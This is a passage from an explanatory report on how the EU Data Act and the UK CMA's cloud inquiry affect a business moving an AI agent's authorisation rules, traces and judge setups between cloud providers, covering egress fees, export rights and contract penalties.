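The Act's other switching rules could help more. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff, a contract must list the kinds of data and digital assets that the customer can transfer, and the notice period for a switch can't exceed two months. Another law firm, Faegre Drinker (2025), says exportable data includes whatever the customer's use of the service generates, except the provider's protected assets, so traces should generally qualify. The Act's introductory text also includes security settings and access rights among a customer's digital assets, so the shop has a good argument that it can export its authorisation rules.

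An exported rule still needs a gateway to enforce it. The Act requires providers of basic infrastructure to help customers get comparable results from the service they switch to. Providers of higher-level services, which probably include AgentCore's gateway and judges, must only offer open interfaces and export data in a common format. A provider may also withhold data about the internal workings of its service if exporting it would expose trade secrets. This exception could cover how a built-in judge reaches its scores.

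Some security products may fall outside the Act altogether. *Cloud providers lose switching fees in January 2027, ACM guidance says* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft guidance from the Dutch competition regulator, the ACM, which reads the Act as covering customers who use a service specifically for its access to shared computing capacity. A sandbox clearly fits that description, but a company buys an identity directory or a threat detector for another purpose, so the provider might argue that the switching rules don't apply.

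The ban still lets providers charge customers who use two clouds side by side for the actual cost of the data transfer, according to Rijo, so a shop that sends its traces to a monitor on another cloud could keep paying its $19 or so a month. TechRound reports that Google has gone further than the law requires by waiving these fees for some services in the EU and the UK.

EU governments and the European Parliament are negotiating amendments to the Data Act. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* describes a compromise text in which the Council would state expressly that providers may include early-termination penalties in fixed-term contracts. Smaller providers, but not AWS or Microsoft, would get some relief for older contracts. EACCNY (2026), a transatlantic business group, reports that the Council wants to adopt the changes before the end of 2026.

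The penalty clause could matter more to the shop than the ban on egress fees, because six months of unused commitment would cost it about 95 times as much as moving a year of traces.

### Voluntary commitments in the UK

The Data Act doesn't protect customers in the UK, where the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ran its own inquiry into cloud services. In July 2025, the inquiry group concluded that competition was not working well and recommended that the CMA investigate whether to give AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status", the UK's rough equivalent of gatekeeper status. According to ICLE, the CMA later decided that voluntary commitments were more proportionate.

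The inquiry had examined egress fees, technical barriers between clouds and the terms on which Microsoft licenses its software to customers of rival clouds. Lower fees would save the shop very little. Work on the technical barriers could eventually make identities and policies easier to move. But the Data Act gives EU customers a legal right to an export, and a voluntary commitment doesn't give the shop that right. A UK company that wants to take its rules, traces and judge instructions with it should therefore put a right to export them in the contract before it builds the agent, while the provider is still competing for its business.
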